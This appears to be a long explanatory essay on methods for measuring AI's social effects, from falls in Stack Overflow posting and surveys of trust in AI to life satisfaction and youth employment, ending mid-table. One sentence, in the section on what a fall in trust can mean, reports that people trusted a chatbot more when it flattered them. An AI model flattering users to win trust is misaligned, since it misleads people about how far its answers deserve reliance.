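ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 affected whole online communities at once, so researchers can study it without randomising anything. They usually compare a community that seems exposed to AI with one that seems less exposed:

effect = change in the exposed community − change in the less exposed community

This method, called difference-in-differences, is only as good as the assumption that the two communities would otherwise have changed in the same way.

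del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, applied it to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. They compared it with its Russian-language version and a Chinese counterpart, whose users had more trouble getting access to ChatGPT, and with two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Six months after the launch, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. The average fall over the six months was 15%.

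Stack Overflow was already shrinking, from roughly 110,000 weekly posts in 2016 to 60,000, a loss of about 7,000 each year. It then lost another 20,000 in six months, a sudden drop that the slow decline can't easily explain. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* puts the monthly peak at 207,000 questions in March 2014, so the July 2026 count was a fall of more than 99%. AI can't have caused the part of that decline that came before 2022.

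In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, such as on law or personal finance, with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts to the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities (95% confidence interval −3.4% to about +14%). An earlier study of Reddit had reported a fall of 8.3%.

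Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis for 66 pretend launch dates before ChatGPT existed, which should show no effect if the method works. For communities devoted to idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, the pretend launches gave an average fall of about 18%, because these communities had been shrinking for years. The real launch date gave almost the same fall, 18.3%, so despite its p-value of 0.002, this result isn't strong evidence that people had taken their questions to a chatbot.

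AI-written posts might have replaced human ones and kept the totals up. To check, Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-text detectors on 274,411 posts. They estimated that by 2024–25 the share written by AI had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. Hiding a fall of 8.3% would have taken a difference of about 5 points. They found no larger rise in advice communities' comments, where people give their answers, but the detectors were poor at recognising comments by two of the four AI models tested.

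The Reddit result doesn't refute the Stack Overflow result. Programmers took up AI early, and their questions often have a definite answer that they can test immediately. Ibrahim and Zaki are right that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites can't rule out a cause specific to Stack Overflow, but they ran their pretend launches only on Reddit data. Most likely, ChatGPT took a large share of the questions from Stack Overflow and few from the other communities.

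A community can ask fewer questions without losing knowledge, since another explanation of how to sort a list adds little when hundreds already exist. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its launch, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in common subjects, where AI models had plenty of training data.

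These percentages are shares of a shrinking total, however. If a site goes from 100 questions a week to 10, and advanced questions go from 15% to 54%, the number of advanced questions still falls from 15 to about 5. A community could therefore produce a smaller amount of difficult knowledge even as its questions get harder on average. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little sign in the first six months that some kinds of posts were lost more than others. Beginners and experts both posted less, and the votes that posts received hardly changed.

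Averages can also mislead when the people being averaged change. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), Stack Overflow users who had mainly asked questions wrote more answers per person after ChatGPT's release, while those who had mainly answered wrote far fewer. But among the regular askers, 4,506 who had sometimes answered stopped doing so, and only 611 started. Those who kept answering had already been more active, which may explain part of the rise in answers per person.

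*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost readers relative to other articles, but its evidence of a drop in editing is inconclusive. Editors may react more slowly than readers. A drop in editing would also harm people who never use a chatbot, because they can't search the answers it gives others in private chats.

### Similar ideas and cooperation in teams

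A group's work can become less varied even as each member's improves. Denton and colleagues cite mounting evidence that AI draws people towards common ideas and forms of expression. Researchers measure this by comparing every person's idea with every other person's. Suppose ten designers working alone come up with ten different ideas for a park, which a jury rates 6 out of 10 on average. Ten others use the same chatbot and their ideas average 7, but six of them propose the same water garden. In that second group, 15 of the 45 possible pairs of ideas match. A study that scored each idea separately would report only the improvement from 6 to 7.

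Researchers can detect this loss without randomising whole groups, as long as participants work separately. They assign individuals to use AI or not, then compare how similar the ideas are within each set. Once people can see each other's work, they may copy it or deliberately avoid it, so researchers have to randomise teams instead.

Studies of how AI affects cooperation need to cover whole teams, because one member's use of AI can affect the others. If someone starts asking a chatbot instead of a colleague, the colleague is interrupted less but also has fewer chances to help, and may hear about problems later. Researchers could record who asks whom for help, or have team members play a game in which each decides how much real money to put into a shared pot. Asking individuals whether AI makes them more productive would miss these effects.

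Much of the writing on such effects contains no data. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being, from searches that ran to the end of 2024. The most common subject was social cohesion, in which they include misinformation, surveillance and the weakening of trust and community bonds. Of the studies on social cohesion, 64% were purely conceptual. About half took a negative view of AI's effects, but because most of the studies collected no evidence, that figure largely reflects what researchers expect.

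### Measuring division

AI can also affect how a community's factions regard one another, particularly through the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Researchers distinguish disagreement about issues from hostility towards the other side, known as affective polarisation. They often measure hostility by asking people to rate their own side and the other side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm):

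affective polarisation = rating of one's own side − rating of the other side

Researchers should report both party ratings as well as the gap between them, because the gap can shrink even when people feel colder towards the other party. For example, a woman who rates her own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. If a new feed makes her disgusted with politics and she now rates them 65 and 20, the gap shrinks to 45, even though her rating of the other party has fallen by 10 points.

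AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), a commentary by Taiwan's former digital minister, recommends "bridging" as a way to reduce division. On the social network X, for example, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and the platform shows a note only if people with differing views rate it helpful. The commentary proposes judging such systems by how quickly notes appear and how much they reduce polarisation. Speed is easy to measure from the platform's records, but it can't replace a survey of how people feel, because a fast note might not change anyone's feelings.

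Spillovers also complicate trials of feeds. A platform can randomly give some users a calmer feed and compare their ratings with other users'. This tests the effect of reading calmer posts, but not whether people would write calmer posts if angry posts no longer got them an audience, because most of their readers would still have the old feed. To test that, the platform would have to change the feed for entire networks of people who follow one another.

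### Measures that communities choose

So far, researchers have decided what counts as a gain or a loss. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that few studies used participatory methods, which involve the people affected. Only 1% of the well-being studies they reviewed examined the effects of producing AI, such as the burden on communities near mines and data centres or the working conditions of data labellers. Some of these communities may hardly use AI, so a survey of users would miss them.

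Taiwan has tried letting citizens decide how to respond to a harm from AI. In 2024, fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of famous people to advertise false investments. The AI Frontiers commentary describes how the government sent 200,000 text messages to randomly chosen recipients, asking what should be done. It then brought together 447 citizens who matched the population by age, education, region and occupation. In groups of ten, they looked for proposals that people with different views could all find reasonable. Parliament unanimously backed new laws within months, and the commentary reports that the scam advertisements were gone by 2025.

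This is limited evidence of effectiveness. The commentary, written by someone who took part in the work, gives no counts of advertisements or money lost and no comparison with a similar country that did nothing. The citizens also chose a policy rather than evaluating a particular AI system. But the same procedure could produce measures. Before a council introduces an AI assistant, a panel drawn by lot could decide what the council must record and what result would count as a failure.

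Local measures are hard to compare. One town might count how many older residents can still reach a human official, while another counts how many people get help in a minority language.

A mix of common and local questions would answer much of this objection. Researchers could compare towns on the common questions, such as life satisfaction, loneliness and whether most people can be trusted, and compare each town's local measures with their levels before the assistant arrived. They would publish the local measures before it arrives so that no one could choose them to fit the results. People in different places may still understand the same question differently, as the differences between Chinese and American answers about trust showed.

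Surveys of small communities are also imprecise. If a town surveys 300 residents and life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2, the average has a margin of error of about 0.23 points. The difference between two such surveys of separate samples has a margin of about 0.32, so the town could easily miss a fall of 0.2. Pooling answers to common questions across many towns would help, but a question that only one town asks can't be pooled. For those questions, the town could survey the same people both times, which usually reduces the error.

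## Public surveys of trust and life satisfaction

National surveys question thousands of people, so they can detect smaller changes than a survey of one town can. Most headlines about "trust in AI" also come from these surveys. The phrase can mean trust in AI products, in the companies that make them, or in the institutions that regulate them. AI may also affect social trust, which is trust in people generally. Someone may trust a chatbot's recipes, distrust its maker with private messages, doubt that the government can control either, and still trust most people.

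### What the surveys ask

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) is one of the largest surveys, with 48,340 online respondents in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs the Global Dialogues, which survey about 1,000 people at a time. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* combines seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The public relations firm Edelman (2026) surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025.

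| Trust in | Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products | University of Melbourne and KPMG | "How willing are you to trust AI", or one use of it | 46% willing |
| AI products | Collective Intelligence Project | How far people trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests | 55% trust them |
| AI companies | Collective Intelligence Project | How far people trust AI companies to do what is right | About 34% trust them |
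| AI companies | Gottfried and colleagues | Confidence "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 8% a great deal or quite a bit, 25% some, 59% not too much or none |
| Regulators | Gottfried and colleagues | Confidence "in the U.S. government to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" | 5% a great deal or quite a bit, 20% some, 67% not too much or none |
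| Regulation | University of Melbourne and KPMG | Agreement with four statements, such as that there are enough safeguards | 43% agree |
| Other people | Edelman | Willingness to trust someone with different values, background, information sources or approaches to social issues | 70% hesitant or unwilling |

In the Melbourne survey, 83% of respondents weren't aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country, but many of them still had an opinion on whether the rules were adequate.

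### How wording changes the answer

The Melbourne researchers randomly assigned each person in their survey to answer questions about AI in general, generative AI, AI in health care, or AI in hiring and promotion. Of those asked about health care, 52% were willing to trust AI, compared with 42% of those asked about hiring. Since the assignment was random, the subject of the questions must explain nearly all of this difference. But the researchers told the health-care group that doctors use the AI to inform their decisions, so some of the extra trust may be trust in doctors.

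Changing the wording of the question makes a similar difference. 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, but 58% agreed that the systems were trustworthy. The Melbourne team attributes this gap to the risk people take when they rely on a system's output or give it personal data, which they don't take when they judge it trustworthy. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that most people find AI trustworthy or that most are unwilling or unsure about trusting it.

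How researchers count middling answers matters even more. In the richer countries of the Melbourne survey, 30% of people had high confidence in big technology companies "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public", 34% had moderate confidence and 36% had low confidence. The report adds the first two groups and describes 64% as confident. Gottfried and colleagues instead emphasise the 59% with little or no confidence in companies. They could have reported that a third of Americans were confident if they had counted the answer "some" as confidence, or only 8% if they had left it out.

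In the Global Dialogues, many more people trust chatbots than trust the companies behind them. But the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* shows that the question about chatbots used the phrase "best interests", while the one about companies used "what is right". A chatbot that helps a tenant win an unfair claim against a landlord serves the tenant's interests without doing what is right. To find out how much of the gap comes from the wording, researchers could randomly choose which phrase each respondent sees when asked about chatbots and companies.

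In *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), the polling company Morning Consult asks people in more than 40 countries whether they trust each of dozens of AI brands to do the right thing. Using one wording throughout makes brands easier to compare, but someone asked about Meta AI may be thinking of the app, of Meta or of its founder.

The most striking result from the Global Dialogues is hard to interpret because reports describe it differently. The 2025 index reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives the same figure for agreement with a different statement, that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than local elected representatives. Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports 37% agreement with a very similar statement. Tech and Social Cohesion's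 *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* says that 30% more people trust their chatbot than their representative.

Overall trust figures don't show how many people trust chatbots but not their representatives. Suppose 55% of people trust chatbots and 25% trust their representatives. If everyone who trusts their representatives also trusts chatbots, 30% of people trust chatbots but not their representatives. If nobody trusts both, the figure is 55%. To find the actual figure, researchers have to compare each person's two answers. The Global Dialogues data are public, so anyone can do this.

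### Testing a trust question with lost wallets

For decades, surveys have measured social trust by asking whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". The question doesn't specify who "most people" are, so a respondent may be thinking of neighbours, strangers or the news. Researchers can check the answers against behaviour by measuring how often people return lost wallets.

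For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other public places in 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee that they had found the wallet nearby and were in a hurry. The wallets were transparent and contained business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with about $13 in them.

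In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, the same researchers later found that more wallets were returned in countries where more people say that others can be trusted. Answers to the trust question therefore seem to reflect something about how the people around respondents behave, at least in comparisons between whole countries.

The *World Happiness Report 2025* examined whether people trust others the right amount. It used a 2019 global poll that asked how likely people thought they were to get a lost wallet back, depending on who found it. Actual return rates in an experiment were about twice as high as people expected. The comparison is loose because the finders in the poll included strangers, while the experiment tested employees at work, some of whom may handle lost property regularly. But it suggests that answers about trust can rank countries fairly well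 even if people almost everywhere are too pessimistic.

The wallet test can also miss honest behavior. The original experiment counted only emails to the owner, so it recorded a failure when an employee put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back. A replication in China, published in *PNAS* in 2023, counted both emails and wallets that employees had kept safe. By that measure, employees were much more honest than the emails alone suggested.

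None of the surveys of trust in AI described above includes a comparable test. The Melbourne team found that people who trust AI more also use it more, with a correlation of 0.48, but both answers come from the same questionnaire. Heavy use also wouldn't show that the trust was deserved. Experiments on reliance have compared trust scores with behaviour, but for a particular system and task rather than a country's attitude to AI.

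A fair equivalent of the wallet test would compare people's expectations with what AI systems do. Researchers could ask 1,000 people in each country how many of ten common health questions a popular chatbot would answer correctly in their language. They would then ask the chatbot those questions and have local doctors mark the answers. If people in one country expected nine correct answers and the chatbot gave six, they would be trusting it too much. People elsewhere who expected five when it gave nine would be missing out on good advice.

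The same idea could work for companies. Researchers could ask people whether they expect a company to delete their conversations when it promises to, and auditors could check whether it does. It is harder to test whether a chatbot acts in people's best interests, which the Global Dialogues ask about, because somebody would first have to decide what those interests are.

### Comparing countries

In the Melbourne survey, willingness to trust AI ranges from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. On average it is 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. Before concluding that Nigerians really trust AI three times as often as Finns do, researchers need to know that the questions work in the same way in both countries. A simple model of an answer is:

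answer = a + b × trust + noise

Here b is how strongly the answer depends on the person's trust, and a is the item's starting point. If b is the same in two countries, researchers can compare how trust relates to other things, such as AI use. To compare averages, they also need a to be the same. Suppose people in two countries trust AI equally, but one country's translation uses a weaker word for "rely", which makes the statement easier to accept and raises a by 0.6 points on a 7-point scale. That country will appear to trust AI more, and the false gap will be larger than the 0.5-point gap between the United States (3.8) and Singapore (4.3) in the Melbourne survey.

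The Melbourne team had one translator put the questions into each language and another put them back into English. This catches plain mistakes, but a faithful translation can still be easier to agree with than the original. If only one of several questions has this problem, researchers can find it statistically, because people in that country will score unusually high on it compared with the other questions. Sun and colleagues found such questions when they compared Chinese and American answers about trust.

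This check fails if people in one country tend to choose higher numbers on every item, because no single item stands out. A better method is to have everyone also rate the same imaginary system, such as a symptom checker that is right eight times out of ten. Suppose people in one country rate real AI systems 5.3 and the imaginary one 5.5, and people in another rate them 3.2 and 3.4. Both groups place real systems 0.2 points below the same standard, so the apparent gap of 2.1 points probably comes from how they use the scale.

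A general habit of agreeing can't explain the whole Melbourne pattern. India is near the top for trust, at 76%, but has the lowest share of people who agree that AI needs regulation, at 48%. Finland has the least trust and the highest share who agree that AI needs regulation, at 86%. If Indian respondents agreed with everything, they would have scored high on both questions.

The samples are a bigger concern because they match each country's population by age, sex and region in most cases, but not by education. The Melbourne report's figures imply that 87% of the Indian sample and 78% of the Nigerian sample had been to university, compared with 35% of the Finnish sample. Few Indian adults have a degree, so the survey represents educated, urban internet users much better than India as a whole. The Melbourne team reports that the differences between advanced and emerging economies remain after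 controlling for age and education. But the Indian sample included only about 130 people who had not been to university, all of them members of an online panel, so the adjusted results are weak evidence about the rest of the country.

People may also hesitate to criticise the authorities in a survey. In China and Norway, among other countries, most people express confidence in their government's use of AI, but Norwegians have less reason to worry about who will read their answers.

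Small samples make some comparisons even less reliable. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that agreement with a question about AI's impact on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. That round had about 1,058 participants from 70 countries, or roughly 15 per country, and a result based on 15 people can have a margin of error of 25 percentage points. The gap between the two regions is probably too large to be chance, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

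### What a fall in trust can mean

The Melbourne researchers repeated some of their questions in 17 countries that they had also surveyed in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The samples were separate but selected in the same way:

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regard AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |
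| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |

The average scores fell less sharply. Willingness to rely on AI dropped from 4.3 to 4.0 on a 7-point scale, but many people still moved from "somewhat willing" to the middle.

Trust in AI fell as use spread, even though people in the survey who use AI more also trust it more. The Melbourne team suggests that people learned from experience what AI gets wrong, including that it invents facts. If so, the decline was warranted, and people's trust now better matches how reliable the systems are.

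But people may also have been thinking of different kinds of AI in the two years. Before ChatGPT, "AI" could bring to mind a film recommendation or a robot. When Pew asked Americans in 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots and science fiction. A lower score might therefore reflect a change in what people pictured rather than in their opinion of it.

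A fall in trust in AI may also be part of a wider loss of trust. University of Oxford researchers found in 2026 that trust in news had fallen in 29 of 48 markets, and that overall trust in news was at its lowest since they began measuring it in 2015. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that Edelman's measure of trust in technology companies fell by 3 percentage points worldwide in a year. Researchers could allow for this by asking the same people about banks, newspapers and hospitals, and checking whether trust in AI fell by more.

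Politics can change survey answers without any change in AI. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%. The share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Many people's answers probably reflected who was in office, although the government's AI policy had also changed.

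Other surveys show more positive trends. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes data from the polling company Ipsos showing that the share of people who think AI products and services bring more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59%. In the Melbourne survey, only 42% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but 26% chose the answer that the two were balanced. Opinion may have recovered since the Melbourne fieldwork ended in January 2025, or the results may differ because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions.

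Researchers can't tell from these trends alone whether AI has become better aligned. Rising trust can be a bad sign, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted a chatbot more when it flattered them. An advertising campaign could also raise trust without any change to the product. To interpret a change in trust, researchers need a separate measure of how the systems behaved over the same period. For example, people would have good reason to trust chatbots' health advice less after companies let advertisers influence it, but if trust fell while the chatbots' error rate halved, the public would have missed an improvement.

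Surveys can measure public trust in AI, which tests of AI systems can't. If most people in a country don't believe that companies will use AI in the public interest, their distrust, whether or not it is justified, may affect whether patients accept a useful diagnostic tool or voters support a law on AI.

Questions about AI's effect on trust in other things also need careful wording. In the Melbourne survey, 70% agreed that they found it hard to trust information online because they didn't know whether it was real or AI-generated. This statement combines distrust with a reason for it, so someone who distrusts the internet because of scams or biased journalists might still agree. Researchers would learn more about how much of the distrust AI has caused if they first asked whether people trust online information, then asked why.

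### A survey combined with trials

A survey can show how many people use AI for something, and a trial can show how it affects them, but neither can show both. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, combines the two methods. Many people had feared that chatbots would mislead voters with false or biased answers.

The institute surveyed a representative sample of 2,499 British adults around the time of the 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote.

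It then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants first rated their agreement with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines on a 7-point scale. They researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. The topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison, because people may change their answers slightly just from seeing the questions twice.

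Participants came to believe more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, particularly on the topics they had researched. The improvement was almost the same for chatbots as for search engines on all four topics, and even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

The two parts fit together as follows:

average effect on voters = share who use chatbots × (effect of using a chatbot − effect of what they would have done instead)

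If chatbots had left each user 0.5 points less accurate than a search engine would have, the average effect across all voters would have been 0.13 × 0.5 ≈ 0.07 points. The trials found almost no difference between chatbots and search engines, so the estimated effect is close to zero for anyone who would otherwise have used a search engine. The trials suggest that chatbots made people better informed if they would otherwise have looked up nothing.

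This calculation assumes that the effect in the trials matches the effect on people who chose to consult a chatbot before voting. These people may have asked different questions, perhaps about a local candidate, about whom chatbots have less information. Someone who already believed a conspiracy theory could have asked leading questions. A future study could reduce this problem by asking survey respondents what they had typed and using those questions in the trial. The models are also old now, and the institute acknowledges that it studied only a handful of them, in short sessions, in one country and one election.

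The design would work well for studying trust. Researchers could ask a representative sample which decisions they would trust a chatbot with, then randomly assign other people to make the same decisions with or without one. For decisions with a known correct answer, the researchers could check whether the public trusts chatbots most where chatbots help most. The voter study's survey and trials measured use and knowledge, so they do not show whether voters' trust was justified.

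### Life satisfaction

There is no good evidence yet that AI has raised or lowered life satisfaction across a country, and few researchers have looked for it. Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed studies published up to the end of 2024 and found that hardly any dealt with subjective well-being. The findings of those that did were slightly more positive than negative, probably because many of them tested tools designed to make people feel better.

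Pew asked American chatbot users directly about AI's effects on them:

| Effect of using chatbots on | Helps (%) | Neither (%) | Hurts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How productive you are | 61 | 29 | 9 |
| How happy you are | 16 | 74 | 9 |
| Your relationships with other people | 13 | 72 | 15 |

Most users report no effect on their happiness or relationships, although slightly more say chatbots have harmed their relationships than helped them. But people can't easily know how happy they would have been without chatbots. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people's views on whether a chatbot had helped their friendships were only weakly related to their scores on a longer measure of social health.

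Expectations are even less informative. In the Global Dialogues, 53% of respondents expected AI to improve community well-being and 23% expected it to make it worse. In the Pew survey, 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. The two surveys asked different people to forecast different things, and neither forecast can substitute for tracking how satisfied people say they are with their lives.

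Annual national surveys of life satisfaction are poorly suited to detecting an effect of AI. About 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support, according to Gottfried and colleagues. If this lowered their life satisfaction by half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, which would be a serious harm, the national average would fall by 0.05 points. Assuming scores have a standard deviation of 2, researchers would need to survey about 25,000 people each year to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Many national surveys question only about 1,000.

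A larger survey would help, but it would not by itself separate the effects of chatbots on life satisfaction from those of prices, wars, elections and illness. Young people's well-being was already declining in some countries before they had chatbots. Comparing users with non-users in the same year doesn't solve this problem either, because Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, and life satisfaction also varies with age.

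Statistics offices could make their surveys much more useful by adding two or three questions about AI, such as how often people use it, whether they confide in it, and whether people close to them do. The last question would help detect spillovers from other people's use, which a question about the respondent's own use would miss. If the same people answered every year, researchers could check whether those who began to confide in a chatbot became less satisfied with their lives. They could also look at the most affected groups separately, where a change of half a point would be much easier to detect than a change of 0.05 points in the national average.

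## Economic statistics

Few national surveys of life satisfaction include questions about AI, but statistics offices have tracked jobs, wages, prices and output for decades, and governments already act on the results. These data cover what people produce, earn and buy, which is only part of how well their lives go.

### Productivity

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Suppose an insurance office of 100 people settles 1,000 claims a day, and could settle 1,100 in the same hours with AI. The office could raise pay, cut premiums or keep the gain as profit. It could also send everyone home earlier, or lay off nine people and still settle 1,000 claims. Productivity rises by about 10% in every case, so the figure doesn't show who benefits. Measured productivity may also rise because the service has got worse. If claimants give up arguing with a chatbot, the office can close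 their files sooner and count them as settled.

Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms. Of those with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, and 31% of these users, or about one in five of all firms that size, had already seen productivity gains. Firms expect larger gains and a moderate fall in employment over the next three years, but no significant cut in their prices. If they are right, little of the benefit will reach customers as lower prices, though customers might still get better products.

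### Consumer surplus

Many people pay nothing for a chatbot, so the benefit they get from it barely appears in national output. Economists try to measure it as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. They ask how much money people would want in return for giving the product up for a month:

consumer surplus = payment needed to give it up − price

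Suppose three people would want $10, $30 and $110 to go without a chatbot for a month. The first two use a free version and the third pays $20. Their surplus is 10 + 30 + (110 − 20) = $130 a month. In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* commentary, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson made the same calculation for the United States, multiplying 82 million users by an average of $98 a month to get about $97 billion for 2024.

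This method measures what people would lose by stopping, which can differ from what they gained by starting. Take a woman who begins to use a chatbot for difficult letters and for company. The table puts made-up monetary values on a month of her life with the chatbot and without it:

| | With the chatbot | If she gave it up | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| Two years later | $75 | $15 | $60 |

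After two years, she has lost touch with the friend she used to call and can no longer write a letter without help. If her life would still be worth $80 a month had she never used the chatbot, then the chatbot has left her $5 a month worse off. But her consumer surplus has tripled, because going without the chatbot has become much more unpleasant.

A rise from $20 to $60 could equally mean that the chatbot has improved. If her life with it were now worth $140 and her life without it still $80, she would also ask for $60 to give it up. Free legal advice may greatly help someone who can't afford a lawyer, and consumer surplus captures such benefits, which output misses. To distinguish these benefits from dependence, researchers need to know how people's lives would have gone without the product. Zhao and colleagues paid participants $40 a week to give up AI, and the participants became slightly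 less lonely, a gain that the price they accepted didn't reflect. Surplus can also be high because people fear being the only one without a product, as in the collective traps that Bursztyn and colleagues studied.

### How researchers estimate exposure to AI

Employment records rarely show who uses AI. Most researchers therefore estimate each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or help with, and compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones.

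One widely used set of ratings comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this by itself, and half if it would need additional software:

exposure = share of tasks sped up by the model alone + 0.5 × share sped up with additional software

If an occupation has 20 equally important tasks, of which the model could speed up six by itself and eight more with other software, its exposure is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. An exposure of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the jobs will disappear, because AI may replace workers or make them more productive and so increase demand for them, as DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, points out. DG Trésor also reports that estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI range from 5% to 60%, depending on the method.

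Other measures are based on what people do with AI. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to occupational tasks and sorts them by whether Claude does the task for the user or helps the user do it. It does not cover work that people do with other companies' models. Researchers can also survey workers directly. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that 35.9% of Canadian workers said they had used generative AI at work in the past year. The share ranged from 16.3% in accommodation and food services to 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services. About a third of workers in professional, scientific and technical services had therefore not used it, but an occupation-based measure would give users and non-users in the same job the same score.

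### Jobs for young people

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, employment was therefore 0.89 in the first group and 1.10 in the second:

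1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. This doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Growth elsewhere offset most of the decline, so total employment at these ages fell by only 1.9%. Employment across all ages rose by about 6%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, even though young workers also left those jobs at a lower rate.

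Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the employment gap among young workers. Several of their checks support an AI explanation. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and the gap for young workers kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people had Claude do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mainly used it as an assistant.

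Other checks weaken that explanation. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already following somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and US employers were advertising fewer jobs in the most exposed occupations by mid-2022. Adjusting for education weakens the explanation even more. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees, with a 95% interval of roughly −19 to +1. Graduates may have been struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI is the cause, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

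Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, also found that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that such hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds fell 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively. Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

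Canadian results give less reason to blame AI. In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that weren't. A later study by the agency, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians face a poor job market, but Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found the weakness concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Many teenagers work in shops and restaurants, where AI is unlikely to have caused the weakness.

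For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard measured AI use more directly, by surveying 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. Users saved about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. Earnings and recorded hours hardly changed, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 2%.

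### Why the results differ

| Study | Who is compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young Americans in more and less exposed occupations | Number employed | 19% shortfall |
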